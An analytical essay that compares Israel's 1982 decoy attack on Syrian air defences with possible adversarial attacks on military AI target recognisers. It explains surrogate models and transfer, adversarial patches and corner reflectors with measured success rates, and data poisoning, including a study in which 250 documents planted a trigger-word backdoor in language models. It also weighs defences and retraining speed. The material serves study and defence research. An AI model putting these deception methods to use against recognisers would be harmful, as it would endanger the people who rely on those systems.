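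The official historians, Webster and Frankland, think the delay in using Window was a mistake and call the German threat a successful bluff. Churchill thinks Britain released it "at about the right time". Webster and Frankland have the better case for the months from October 1942, when Britain knew the secret was out but still accepted losses to protect it. Production problems also caused some of the delay, because as late as April 1943 the factories were making too few strips, and of the wrong size.

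Two other points favour Churchill. Bomber Command had only about 500 aircraft with crews ready each day at the start of 1943 but could send nearly 800 on one night in July, so a few weeks of German confusion were worth more by then. Britain also used the delay to modify its own radars against chaff. According to O'Dell, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had been so alarmed by German tests of the same idea in 1942 that he forbade further work on it, even on defences. This secrecy hurt Germany more than the delay hurt Britain, because the German defenders had no counter ready when the strips fell on Hamburg.

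### What the model omits

Britain and Germany had both thought of chaff, but each held it back because it expected the other to copy it, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* also explains. Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out such expectations. Its opponent discovers countermeasures at a fixed rate, without considering what the owner might be saving. They leave a two-sided version to future research.

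An opponent who anticipates a surprise could change the answer in either direction. If Syria had suspected that Israel had a new method, it might have moved its batteries at once, and Israel would have gained nothing by waiting. If Syria had feared the method enough to withdraw the missiles, Israel would have gained from it without using it. In fact, the Syrians expected their missiles to do as well as they had in 1973. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent that follows his rule behaves normally when the stakes are small and saves its surprises for when they are large, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. For example, Israeli drones had flown over the Bekaa for a year without an attack.

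The model also assumes that the stakes in each period don't depend on what the owner did before. But a successful attack can destroy the opponent's ability to recover, and the owner may then no longer need the countermeasure. The clearest example is the 1967 attack on Arab airfields, which Israel could not have repeated but did not need to.

Adding lasting damage to the worked example lowers the threshold only slightly. Suppose each use gains an extra 0.2 because the opponent needs time to rebuild. With *P* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1, the owner should then act when the stakes reach about 0.43 instead of 0.49. The threshold falls by less than 0.2 because a saved countermeasure would also do the extra damage later. Waiting becomes pointless only if the damage is great enough to end the contest. In June 1982 Israel destroyed equipment that the Soviet Union could replace, and Syria began moving in new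 batteries the same night.

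## The case that military AI could be beaten in the same way

In 1982 each Syrian crew decided for itself whether a radar echo was a bomber. Armed forces now give software a growing share of that work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military uses a system called Maven for targeting decisions, among other tasks, in the war with Iran. It also reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nothing suggests that anyone caused that mistake on purpose, but an opponent who could cause such mistakes at a chosen moment would have much of the advantage that Israel gained by using decoys against the Syrian crews.

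A prepared attacker might secretly study one type of recognition software and find objects that it misidentifies. The attacker could then use those objects against every copy at once, and strike before the owner could repair the software or switch it off. No published work appears to compare the 1982 attack with attacks on AI, so the parallel is an inference. The evidence for it is much stronger for some stages of the attack than for others.

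### How a recogniser learns, and how an attacker can mislead it

A learned recogniser is software trained on examples to detect or classify objects in sensor data. To train one to recognise tanks, engineers supply thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the answers mostly match the labels. The recogniser then gives each new image a label and a confidence score, and the system ignores objects that score below a threshold the user sets. Because engineers don't specify what a tank looks like, the weights depend on whatever distinguished the examples, which may be the shape of the turret or the tracks in the mud beside it.

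An adversarial input is an object or signal designed to make a recogniser give a wrong answer. To see why this can work, suppose a simplified recogniser multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results to get a score. If somebody changes every pixel by one step up or down at random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by the square root of 10,000, or 100. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every step to lower the score, which reduces it by 10,000. The two altered images would look about equally close to the original, but the chosen changes move the score a hundred times as far.

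The arithmetic is more complicated in real recognisers, which pass an image through many layers of such sums, but an attacker can still use the weights to search for changes that add up. Researchers call full knowledge of the weights "white-box" access. An attacker without it can build a surrogate model, an imitation of the target system, and test attacks on that first. If an attack that works on the surrogate also works on the target, it has transferred.

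The surrogate does not need to be exact. Suppose it has the right sign for only 60 per cent of the simplified recogniser's weights. Then 6,000 of the attacker's steps lower the real score and 4,000 raise it, for a net reduction of 2,000, still 20 times the typical effect of random changes. With 51 per cent, the net reduction would be only 200. Transfer often works because recognisers trained on similar images for the same task tend to depend on similar patterns.

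DARPA's *SABER*, a programme description from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, dates the first demonstrations of the idea to 2014. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which RAND describes as a large sticker with a colourful pattern that works in a digital image or as a printed object. With a printed patch, an attacker no longer had to break into a computer to alter the image. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested patches on pictures taken from above.

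An attacker can also poison the data used to train the recogniser. The Modern War Institute at West Point explains that poisoning requires some control over the training data, whereas an attack with adversarial inputs requires, at a minimum, control over what reaches the system in operation. The US National Academies warn that camouflage and deception can also poison training data. A force that knows when an opponent is photographing it could display misleading equipment for years, and the opponent's engineers might train on the pictures. In the worst case, poisoning creates a backdoor, so the recogniser works normally until a particular trigger appears.

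The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. A trigger word then made the models produce gibberish. Making an image recogniser miss a tank is a different task, so the number does not apply to it, but the study suggests that poisoning can take less material than people had assumed.

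Israel's year of harmless drone flights had probably misled the Syrian crews in a similar way.

### The stages of 1982 and their counterparts

| Stage | Israel in 1982 | Possible attack on learned recognisers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Drones recorded radar signals for a year | Watch what the opponent's systems attack and what they ignore | Analogy only |
| Reproduce | A library of signals and simulated SA-6 sites | Capture a copy of the recogniser or build a surrogate | Computer experiments |
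| Design decoys | Samson and Delilah drones | Patterns or reflectors that cause wrong answers | Physical tests on cars, and radar simulations |
| Rehearse | Practice in the Negev desert | Test the decoys on the surrogate | Computer experiments |
| Deceive many units at once | Most crews fired at the decoys | Use the same decoys against every copy | Evidence from civilian systems, none from combat |
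| Strike before recovery | Anti-radiation missiles, then bombers | Attack while the recognisers are giving wrong answers | Analogy only |

Observation is harder than it was in 1982. Israel could record Syrian radar signals from a safe distance because a radar has to transmit. A camera transmits nothing, so an attacker can watch only what the opponent does, such as which vehicles a drone circles or a missile dives at. Each observation gives one answer to one image, without the software's confidence score, and a person may have overruled the software. *SABER* lists "model stealing", in which an attacker collects a system's answers and uses them to train an imitation, among the risks that researchers have confirmed in theory. An attacker can collect thousands of answers in the laboratory, but far fewer on a battlefield.

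A military AI system may be easier to capture and test than a human crew. An essay in IEEE Spectrum noted that many AI systems were moving some of their computation onto the sensors. If a drone carries its recogniser on board, an attacker who recovers the wreck may get a working copy to test decoys on, unless the owner has protected it. Israel could not test its decoys on a Syrian crew this way before the attack.

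The closest published proposal, in the Australian defence journal The Forge, is to use poisoning, evasion and corruption of models to help Australian forces surprise an enemy that has a network of sensors. For example, a system that sorts normal flights from unusual ones could miss a long-range patrol if an opponent spoiled the sorting. The example is hypothetical, but it would leave the commander acting on a false picture, as the 1982 attack did.

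### Deceiving detectors that look down on cars

The evidence is strongest for the decoys. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars in overhead images from a vehicle detector that used YOLOv3, a widely used but older design. They had white-box access to the detector, which they describe as a way to measure the upper limit of its vulnerability. They did all the work on a workstation with one consumer graphics card.

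They first pasted the patterns into images on a computer. The results below use mean average precision, a score that reaches 100 per cent when a detector finds every car, places it correctly and raises no false alarms.

| Position of the pattern | No pattern | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Three strips around the car | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| Two strips beside the car | 56% | 40% | 11% |

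Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the design of the patterns and not to the covering of the car. The table only partly supports this for the roof, where the random pattern took 36 points off the score and the designed one took off 50. Covering the roof with random colours therefore had about 70 per cent of the designed pattern's effect, and old-fashioned camouflage might achieve much of the same effect without any knowledge of the recogniser. The design made a larger difference to the detector's confidence in each car, which fell by 73 per cent with the designed roof pattern and by 29 per cent with the random one.

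Woo and Lee also report results for printed patterns on and around three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and by a drone about 60 metres above a car park. Roof patterns reduced the detector's average confidence to 20–34 per cent of its normal level in the street footage and 21–75 per cent in the car park footage. Woo and Lee cite another publication beside these results, so the filming may be older than their paper.

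Whether those reductions would hide a car in practice depends on the detection threshold. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and the user ignores anything below 0.5. At 34 per cent of normal, the score falls to 0.31 and the car disappears from the user's screen. At 75 per cent, it falls to 0.68 and the car stays on the screen. Military drones also usually view targets from much farther away than 60 metres, and a pattern covers fewer pixels at that distance.

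### Deceiving recognisers that read radar images

Radar imagery is more relevant to a comparison with 1982, and it may be better suited to deception. A synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes received at many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud, but people find the pictures hard to interpret. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that the user is therefore likely to depend on software, and that an attacker has less need to make the deception look natural.

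Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send a radar signal back towards its source. Unlike chaff, the reflectors add only a few bright spots to the radar picture of one vehicle. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew which direction the radar would look from, but this team used a program to search for arrangements that worked from all round the vehicle.

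Their main target was AConvNet, a recogniser designed for radar images. It identified 99.6 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Four reflectors, with plates 30 centimetres long, made it mislabel 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously identified correctly.

| Reflectors | Arrangement | Images given a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Designed | 40.7% |
| 4 | Random, but covering all directions | 7.4% |
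| 4 | Designed | 69.1% |
| 8 | Designed | 82.2% |

In this test, unlike the roof test, most of the effect came from the deliberate choice of the reflectors' positions. Four equally bright reflectors in random positions hardly disturbed the recogniser. This is much better evidence than the roof test that an attacker who studies a recogniser can gain something that plain camouflage would not provide.

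In the same experiment, Lemeire and colleagues tested surrogates by designing an arrangement on one model and using it against another. An arrangement designed on AConvNet caused errors in 76.9 per cent of images when used against AlexNet, a higher rate than against AConvNet itself. Most other pairs of models produced lower error rates, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest target to fool whichever surrogate was used. All five models had been trained on the same public collection of images of military vehicles. A real attacker would have to guess which images the opponent had used, so 76.9 per cent is close to a best case for the attacker.

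The scoring also counts any wrong label as a success. If a recogniser labels a T-62 tank as a self-propelled gun, the recogniser's owner will probably fire on the tank anyway. To protect the tank, an attacker needs the recogniser to label it as a civilian lorry or miss it, which is harder. Confusion between military vehicles would be more useful to an attacker who wanted a cheap vehicle to pass for a missile launcher and draw fire.

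According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on radar imagery when the paper appeared. Both experiments still support the limited claim that an attacker with a good copy of a recogniser can often make it fail, and may sometimes succeed with an imperfect copy.

### One model in every unit

The 15 or so SA-6 batteries in the Bekaa had the same radars and missiles, and their crews had similar training, so they could all fail for the same reason. Once Israel had a decoy that drew fire from one battery, it could expect the decoy to work on most of the others.

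Two copies of the same recognition software normally give the same answer to the same image, while human crews vary more because one may be suspicious when another is tired. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an essay in Small Wars Journal by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, illustrates this with an American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado returning from a strike mission over Iraq in 2003. Ruzic writes that the fault then lay in a single battery's identification system, whereas today every unit running the same model would have it. He is arguing for stricter testing and gives no measurements, but the point about copies is hard to dispute.

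The images will still differ, because each unit looks from its own angle and distance. Let *q* be the chance that a decoy works against the shared model at all, and *r* the chance that a decoy that works deceives any particular unit. The average chance of deceiving a unit is then *qr*. The next table keeps that average at 0.7 for 19 units, the number of batteries in the Bekaa attack, and changes only how likely the units are to fail together.

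| How the units fail | *q* | *r* | At least 15 deceived | All 19 deceived | None deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |
| Partly together | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Completely together | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates for any real system.*

If the units are independent, the attacker is unlikely to deceive nearly all of them. A shared model raises that chance to about 70 per cent, but it also makes the attack more likely to fail completely, as the shared risks in Israel's own plan did.

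Rehearsal can remove most of that risk. If the attacker tests the decoy on a captured copy and deceives it, the decoy is known to work against the shared model, and the chance of deceiving at least 15 units in the second row of the table rises from 0.74 to 0.92. If the test fails, the attacker can change the decoy and try again without the opponent noticing. When units fail independently, the attacker learns much less about the rest from testing one. The ability to rehearse is the best reason to think that a force with one recogniser could be easier to defeat all at once than the Syrian batteries were. This assumes that the captured copy matches the version in use on the day of the attack.

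Shared failure is also hard to spot. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when AI agents built on one model all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Ivry wanted two confirmations that each battery was dead. If two drones with independent faults each miss a vehicle one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If they run the same model and fail together, that rises to one time in ten, and the second report adds no information.

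Buying different recognisers may not solve the problem. A 2023 study described by Stanford HAI examined groups of commercial AI systems, including ones that recognise images, and found patterns of shared failure that tests of a single model would not reveal. Products that look separate may also have a common origin, because developers draw on the same public tools, datasets and ready-trained models, as Lohn (2021) explains in *Poison in the Well*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSET. An attacker who poisons one of these could affect every product built on it. These findings come from civilian systems, and armed forces may use more varied or more private data.

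### What the attacker could do with the confusion

The Syrian crews emptied their launchers at decoys. A force with self-guided munitions could waste them in the same way. Suppose it sends 100 munitions against 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys that its target-recognition software cannot tell apart. On average, only 25 would aim at real vehicles. If the decoys cost less than the munitions, the side using decoys would gain even without a follow-up strike.

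The owner might also take longer than Syria did to realise that it was under attack. Syrian missile crews, with shells and missiles already landing on them, asked for help within 20 minutes. If a recogniser gives wrong answers, its owner may blame dust or bad light. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, finds that a deliberate attack is hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. The longer the owner spends looking for a technical fault, the longer the attacker has to strike.

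RAND's researchers based their findings on an analysis of five scenarios, and they also think that attacks on AI may tip the balance towards the offence. Scenarios can help identify a danger, but they cannot establish how likely it is. No public experiment has tested the last stage of the comparison, in which a strike succeeds because the defender's recognisers have failed.

The attacker might need far less time than the nine years Israel spent preparing. RAND expects the spread of these techniques to also help non-state groups, though such groups would still need another weapon to exploit the confusion.

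### What defence researchers are testing

An earlier RAND study gives much less cause for concern. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects were not feasible in military operations because the attacker would have to know too much about the target system. This is still a strong objection to the comparison. The best reply is that a patient attacker can acquire that knowledge. Israel also knew too little about the SA-6 to defeat it in 1973, but had learned enough by 1982. Newer methods may also need less knowledge. The simulated reflectors, for example, worked without information about the radar's direction.

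DARPA has paid for work on both attack and defence. Its earlier GARD programme produced a virtual testbed, a set of software tools and a collection of images for studying physical patches, according to NDTV. Its current programme, SABER, aims to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team will attack AI-enabled ground and air systems that US forces could deploy within one to three years.

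DARPA started the programme because it did not know how serious the danger was. It states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, where they control the data and can look inside the AI. But the lack of public demonstrations is weak evidence that the attacks would fail, because a government with a working method would have good reason to keep it secret until it was needed.

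The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is most concerned about combined attacks. He says researchers have studied separate ways to attack AI but have not fully explored how an adversary could combine them "to cause real harm on the battlefield". The Israeli air force reached a similar conclusion about missiles in January 1974, when it asked for a system rather than a single weapon.

BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract to assess AI systems with physical deception, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The software company Kitware is developing physical attacks to test ground vehicles and helicopters. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that SABER begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four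 exercises and tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

These exercises could replace some of the analogies with evidence, particularly if the red team has to work out from the outside how a system behaves and then deceive several copies at once. DARPA asked for proposals by May 2025 and gave the programme 24 months, so it will not finish before 2027. The most useful results may well stay classified.

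## Why a win against military AI may be harder or shorter

Most successful attacks on recognisers took place on a computer or within about 60 metres of a camera, and the attacker usually knew the software. An attacker in a war would probably know less and have to deceive sensors much farther away. The owner could also correct the software afterwards, which Syria could not do with a wrecked radar. An attack like Israel's in 1982 might therefore fail at the start, or succeed and lose its effect within days.

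### Guessing which model the opponent uses

An attacker who cannot capture the opponent's recogniser has to design a pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested how well this works. They designed a roof decal with full knowledge of two models, pasted it onto vehicles in simulated aerial images, and ran the images through those two models and several others. Any object on a roof can confuse a model, so they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size from that of the designed one.

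| Model | What it does | Used to design the decal? | Success due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Marks the vehicle's pixels | No | 60% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Marks the vehicle's pixels | Yes | 13% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Marks the vehicle's pixels | No | 2% |
| RetinaNet | Draws a box round the vehicle | Yes | 2% |
| YOLOv8n | Draws a box round the vehicle | No | 0.5% |

The decal worked best on a model that was not used to design it, and hardly worked on SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of one used in the design. An attacker who rehearsed on the wrong model could therefore badly misjudge the chance of success. Knowing the model did not guarantee success either. The design never added more than 2.6 percentage points against the four models that draw boxes, including RetinaNet, which the team knew everything about.

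Other attacks have worked better on unfamiliar models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage edited onto vehicles in photographs lowered the average precision of unfamiliar detectors by at least 47.1 per cent. An attacker can also design a pattern using two models at once, so that it relies less on the quirks of either one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns made this way weakened detectors outside the original pair.

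These results are hard to compare with the decal test, partly because camouflage can cover much more of a vehicle. The comparison also depends on how success is counted. Shrestha and colleagues found that an ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the raw success against models that draw boxes around objects. A design can look much better than it is if the effect of an ordinary one isn't subtracted.

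### Distance, angle and weather

Even against SegFormer-B0, which the designers knew, the decal's effect depended on the camera's position. Shrestha and colleagues report that it succeeded in 69 per cent of cases when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. It succeeded in 29 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and in none when the camera was more than 60 degrees from overhead.

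A camera captures less detail from higher up. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. At twice the height it is only 18 pixels wide, and its finer features blur together. A longer lens would restore the detail that helps the drone's recogniser find a vehicle, but it would also make the decal's pattern clearer. The fall in the decal's effect at 50 metres therefore does not mean that a high-flying military drone with a good camera is safe. A longer lens does not help the attacker when the camera is far off to one side, because the camera then barely sees the roof.

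The team also printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs taken from the equivalent of about 20 to 50 metres, the decal never hid a vehicle. If the true success rate were 12.1 per cent, as the simulation predicted, all 21 attempts would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. The test is further weakened because the photographs came from only seven camera positions. It suggests that printing may spoil the effect but does not establish this.

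Woo and Lee had better results with full-size cars, but they compared each patterned car with an uncovered one, so part of the effect may have come from simply covering the car. The design that worked best in their computer tests was also not the best outdoors. Strips laid around the car did best on the computer, where they left the detector with 14 per cent of its normal confidence. In the street they left 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another, while roof patterns left no more than 34 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips and changes in the camera's view may have reduced the effect.

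Bad weather hindered the attacker less than distance or angle did. When Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light to their images, the roof pattern's effect on confidence fell only from 73 to 64 per cent. These changes harmed the defender more, cutting the detector's score on cars with no pattern from 56 to 34 per cent.

Printed patterns can work very well at close range. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector identified a pedestrian with more than 90 per cent confidence when the person held a blank sheet of paper, but missed the person when an A4 sheet carried the pattern. The camera was never more than 20 metres away.

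An army would also want one pattern that it could issue to every vehicle, which is much harder to make than a pattern for a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested both kinds on 24 images taken from almost directly overhead. A printable pattern made for one image succeeded every time, while the single decal for all vehicles succeeded in 10 of the 24. The lower figure is the relevant one because the army cannot know in advance exactly what each drone will see.

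### Several sensors and a human check

A printed pattern does not affect radar, so if a force combines a camera with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the attacker may have to deceive both sensors.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the reports. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of deceiving each of two sensors, independently. If the system accepts a target that either sensor reports, the attacker must deceive both to hide a real vehicle, and the chance of that is one in four. But a decoy then has to deceive only one sensor, so its chance of success is three in four. If the system accepts only targets that both sensors report, a decoy has a one in four chance of success, but a real vehicle has a three in four chance of escaping. A second sensor therefore cannot give full protection against both kinds of deception, and the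 owner has to decide whether it is worse to miss a real vehicle or to accept a decoy.

Researchers have tested combinations of sensors mainly on self-driving cars. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled camera and lidar together and evaded every combined detector the team tried. In 2022 another team defeated eight widely used systems, some of which combined camera and lidar, by feeding false signals to the lidar alone. In a 2024 study, researchers attacked camera, lidar and radar at once with a single object.

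These results show that systems with extra sensors can still be deceived, but the results come from roads, where an attacker can get close. According to *SoK* (2026), an attacker trying to make a car's camera and lidar both report an object that isn't there would need a clear line of sight from roughly 10 to 100 metres away and would have to time the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at motorway speed moves about 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, enough to misalign the two signals. Nobody has yet demonstrated this attack, and it would be harder against a drone several kilometres away.

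Less is known about cameras combined with radar, a more likely pair for a military system. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic test of such systems. It found weaknesses in the five systems it examined, but only in simulated attacks on recorded data.

Human checks are a separate obstacle, since a person looking at a photograph of a car with a garish pattern on its roof will still see a car. When the US Navy hunts for mines, for example, its underwater drones pick out suspicious objects and sailors review the images before declaring an area clear, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*.

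Human review works less well if reviewers see only what the software selects. They can reject a fish trap that the software has called a mine, but they can't find a mine in an image it never sent them. The same article reports that the software lets the Navy use ten fewer sailors on some missions. A force that saves labour this way has fewer people to spare if the software fails. Reviewers also need time. The Syrians who fired at Israeli decoys in 1982 were human operators with perhaps a minute and a half to decide.

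### Correcting the software

The best argument that a win would be short is that a recogniser's owner can retrain it and send the new version to every unit. The Navy's mine-hunting programme, Project AMMO, is the best-documented military example.

Domino Data Lab, the company that supplies much of the software, says it cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days, and delivery to the underwater drones from 6 months to 6 days. Nick Ksiazek, a Marine Corps major, told gCaptain that delivery time had fallen from six months to less than a week. The Navy used to take the drones out of the water to load a new model, but now sends it when they surface. Verdict reports a similar improvement from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that helped run the project.

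All these figures come from the seller or from officials involved in the project. The Navy did not immediately comment when Reuters reported Domino's claims in May 2026, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). But even if the true time were a month, it would be far shorter than the year and a half the two steps used to take one after the other.

Fast training is not enough by itself. Going by the old figures, if the Navy had cut retraining to six days without speeding up delivery, a correction would still have taken more than six months to reach the drones.

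Learning to recognise a new mine is easier than recovering from a deception, because the Navy knows the mine exists and can collect pictures of it, whereas the victim of a deception first has to notice it. A decoy leaves wreckage that somebody can photograph, but a vehicle that the recogniser misses produces no report. The recogniser's owner needs another source of information, such as a ground patrol, to discover the miss.

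A few good checks could be enough to show that a recogniser is failing. Suppose it normally misses one vehicle in ten, and its owner compares its reports with ten vehicles that soldiers have seen. It would miss five or more by chance in only about one in 600 such checks. Military Times reports that the Navy's software monitors how well models perform in the field and identifies failures, which should make such checks easier. But the owner would still have to work out whether an opponent caused the failures, and how.

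Defences built against known deceptions may not work against new ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences, most of which find and remove suspicious patterns before the detector examines the image. Under attack, the detectors' average precision at finding people was 31 per cent without a defence and 77 per cent with the best one. Some defences did much worse against types of pattern that were not in their training.

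| Defence | Pattern it had not trained on | Precision before retraining | Precision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | AdvCloak | 4% | 71% |
| SAC | AdvTshirt | 34% | 64% |
| Adyolo | AdvCloak | 18% | 22% |
| Adyolo | AdvTshirt | 8% | 38% |
| NAPGuard | AdvCloak | 52% | 73% |

The retraining used a much wider range of patterns but still left out these two. SAC recovered without being trained on the pattern that had defeated it, which is encouraging for the defender. But Adyolo was retrained on the same extra patterns and barely improved against AdvCloak, so an owner cannot assume that a broader collection will be enough.

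An attacker who knows the defence can also design a pattern to get past it, as Zheng and colleagues did with several defences. The PAD defence held up well but needed about 30 seconds per image, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. Outdoors, PAD also tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them from the image.

PAD's mistake is a good reason for armed forces not to rush approval. A new version that can detect camouflaged targets may also have started misclassifying ambulances as lorries, and testers need time to find out. Domino says that its updates met the Navy's accreditation requirements, but the published times do not show how long approval took. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in March 2025 that the American acquisition system was "ill-suited to the rapid tempo of modern technological innovation", according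 to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). That criticism is about acquiring technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence that approving an update would be slow.

### How quickly the two sides adapt in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives a better idea of how fast armed forces adapt when an opponent is trying to stop them. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research centre CNA, said the cycle of new drones and new defences takes two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA also quotes the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who thinks it usually takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian ones by three to six months.

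Larger systems have taken longer to improve. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) study that found Russian air defences struggled early in the war but had become a major obstacle to Ukraine's long-range drones nearly four years later.

| Contest | Kind of change | Time to adapt | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them, both sides | Software and hardware | 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett |
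| Drones and defences against them, both sides | Software and hardware | Usually a few months, sometimes weeks | Kirichenko |
| Russian responses to Ukrainian innovations | Software, hardware and tactics | 3 to 6 months | Defense.info |
| Russian air defence against long-range drones | Tactics and hardware | Nearly 4 years | RUSI |

These figures are observers' estimates of the general pace, and they don't measure the time from a device's first use to the first effective countermeasure. The last figure also counts from the start of the war instead of the first long-range drone attack, which makes the adaptation look slower than it was.

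The difference between software and hardware is clearest in jamming. In GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, technical experts describe Ukrainian control software for small drones that detects jamming as it happens and switches to another frequency. Once the software is on the drone, the response takes almost no time. But a radio can change frequency only within the range its parts allow. Beyond that, the drone needs new equipment, such as the spare radios and extra receivers the experts also mention, which somebody has to make and fit to every aircraft.

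A central change to software or a service can be very fast, but only the side that controls it can make one. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, without touching their equipment. The Institute for the Study of War soon reported that the block was already making it harder for Russia to attack Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges. Russia could not undo the block with its own software and looked for alternatives. It already had a partial substitute in mesh networks, in which radios pass messages from one to the next, and had used them since late 2025 to communicate with drones at long range.

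In Ukraine, the closest equivalent to the recognisers an attacker might want to deceive is machine-vision guidance, which lets a drone steer itself to a target after jamming has cut off its pilot. Nobody appears to have published how long either side took to deceive this guidance or how long the other then took to correct it, and similar timings for decoys are also missing. The figures from Ukraine are therefore mostly evidence about radios, aircraft and tactics.

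Bendett's range gives little reason to assume that modern armies always recover faster than Syria did. Syria's first successful missile ambush came about six and a half weeks after the battle, well within that range, though one ambush did not restore its air defences.

### Deceiving a recogniser and destroying what depends on it

In 1982 Israel used the short time its decoys and jamming gave it to destroy Syrian radars and launchers, so a crew that realised its mistake an hour later had nothing left to fire. An AI target recogniser, by contrast, still works after it has been deceived, and its owner can use what the deception revealed to improve it. The attacker may then have revealed a secret method and gained only a few hours of confusion.

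Suppose an army has 20 launchers whose munitions all use the same target-recognition software. At noon on Monday its opponent attacks for two hours using a new camouflage pattern, and the software fails. The army's corrected software arrives at noon on Wednesday.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Notice that the recogniser is failing | 8 |
| Collect and label examples | 10 |
| Retrain | 6 |
| Test and approve | 18 |
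| Send the new version to the launchers | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates for any real system.*

Training takes only 6 of the 48 hours, so doing it twice as fast would save 3 hours. Cutting approval from 18 hours to 6 would save 12. Even then, the correction would arrive a day and a half after the attack began, long after it had ended.

Two hours may be enough if the attacker only wants to move a column of vehicles across a bridge, because the vehicles would already be across when the corrected recogniser came into use two days later.

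The attacker might instead use the two hours to destroy 15 of the 20 launchers. The update would then restore only the remaining five, and the army would have to build or buy replacements for the others. This is the closest parallel to the Bekaa, but the attacker would need weapons that can find and hit the launchers while the deception lasts.

If the attacker destroys nothing and needs protection for two weeks, the deception would cover only the first two days. The attacker would need seven different deceptions, each effective for two days, to cover the whole period, and would have to be exceptionally well prepared to have that many in reserve.

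A temporary deception could have been enough for Israel in June 1982, because its army needed the advantage for only 46 hours. If Syria had taken 48 hours to correct its mistakes, Israeli aircraft could have kept flying freely until the ceasefire without destroying a single battery, but Israel would have lost the advantage about halfway through if Syria had taken only a day. Destroying the batteries made Israel much less dependent on how quickly Syria corrected its mistakes.

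An army whose target-recognition software has been deceived may not have to wait for an update. Once it suspects a deception, it can switch off the software and let people choose the targets. They might handle only a quarter as many, but having that capacity within a few hours could be more useful than having full capacity when the update arrives. This works only if the army still has enough trained people and its munitions accept human guidance. The attacker can try to prevent it by jamming the links between operators and munitions, which could also delay the update.

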